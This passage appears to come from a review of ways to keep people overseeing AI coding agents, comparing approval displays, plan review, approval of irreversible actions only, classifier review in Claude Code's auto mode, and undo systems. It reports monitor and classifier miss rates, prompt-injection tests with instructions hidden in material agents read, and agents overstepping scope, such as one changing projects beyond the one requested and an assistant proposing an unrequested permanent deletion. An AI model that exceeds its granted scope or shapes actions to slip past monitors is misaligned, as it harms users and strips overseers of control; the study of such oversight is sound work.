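| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 39 minutes |
| Details, original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 64 minutes |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 55 minutes |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points could easily be chance, since its 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, the two fullest displays did equally well.

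The better display takes twice as long to read as the short description, so at 100 requests an hour, reading it would take nearly the whole hour. The display is practical only if something else reduces the number of requests.

Showing people a summary of an action's consequences may also lead them to trust a wrong summary. The displays in the experiment were always correct, but in a separate test the monitor failed to identify 13 of 120 violations, including six that it marked as unknown. A reviewer who sees a clear statement of the consequences may have less reason to look for any that are missing. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing people with deliberately wrong summaries.

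### Reviewing the plan

Someone who approves one command at a time may never notice that the whole approach is wrong. Reviewing a plan before work starts addresses this, and takes one decision instead of dozens. People seem to engage with plans, as Claude Code users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of individual requests.

Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, so rejections alone do not show whether plan review catches danger. To find out, researchers would have to hide a harmful step in some plans and count how many people find it, as Anthropic did with single commands.

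The new risk is that the agent departs from the plan after the person has stopped watching. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it also changed others. The harness could compare each action with the approved plan and ask for approval again only when they differ. Checks partway through might also help. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end, although this preference does not show that they caught more errors.

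### Asking only about irreversible actions

Most approval requests concern actions that would do little lasting harm, and reading them wastes attention. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If only these actions needed approval, an agent taking 100 actions an hour would average less than one request an hour, and the person could spend ten minutes on each. Mitchell and colleagues want designers to add deliberate friction at strategic points, and users might tolerate it for these requests.

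People sometimes approve an action they know is permanent. Participants in Yan's study could see that the assistant proposed to permanently delete an old timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do. With per-action approval, 35% of participants allowed the deletion. Under participants' own rules, 59% of those who received the request allowed it.

Under this approach, an irreversible action that the software fails to recognise runs without anyone seeing it. The build command that exposes a login key looks harmless. Read-only access also looks harmless, and 98% of the practitioners were more willing to allow it, but reading a password is the first step in leaking it. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent taking 100 actions an hour for 20 hours a week would take about 16 irreversible actions a week. If the software missed one in ten of these, one or two a week would go ahead unreviewed.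 The 0.8% is uncertain because Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify the actions.

### Letting another model review

Automated review targets human inattention, because a classifier judges the hundredth command the same way as the first. In August 2026, Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In Anthropic's study with the 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and this rate did not fall in longer sessions.

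Anthropic's figures suggest that keeping a person as a second check behind the classifier would add little. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. They tended to miss the same commands, which suggests that the two checks were not independent.

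A classifier that refers doubtful cases to a person also depends on that person's judgement. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model correctly referred every overreach action to participants, who then approved 46% of them. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so the person takes over in the most problematic sessions.

Attackers can also design actions to look safe to the classifier. In tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, hid instructions in the material that the agent read, and tried 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded in auto mode, but this is weak evidence for the classifier, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average against the same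 models without it. Repeated attempts at one scenario are also not independent, and failure in all 72 scenarios is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on new ones.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constant approval requests but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version could stop a malicious package whose instructions look like a normal step in running a test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

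### Making actions reversible

An undo function lets users reverse errors that nobody caught beforehand. Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as with an ordinary file system, and needed less of the user's attention.

But the user still has to review the changes at the end, and may accept 200 of them as carelessly as they would have approved 200 commands. That review is the only protection when the agent misses the damage, as it did in three of the earlier file tests. If people expect to be able to undo an agent's work, they may also give it more freedom, including access to secrets, where undoing doesn't help.

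The undo period has to be long enough for someone to notice the problem. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the harm, most noticed at once, but about one in ten noticed only later. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This puts the person on the loop instead of in it. A proper judgement took 33 seconds with Hossain and colleagues' clearest display, so a ten-second countdown would allow less than a third of the time needed. An undo that still works the next day would protect the user much better than a countdown.
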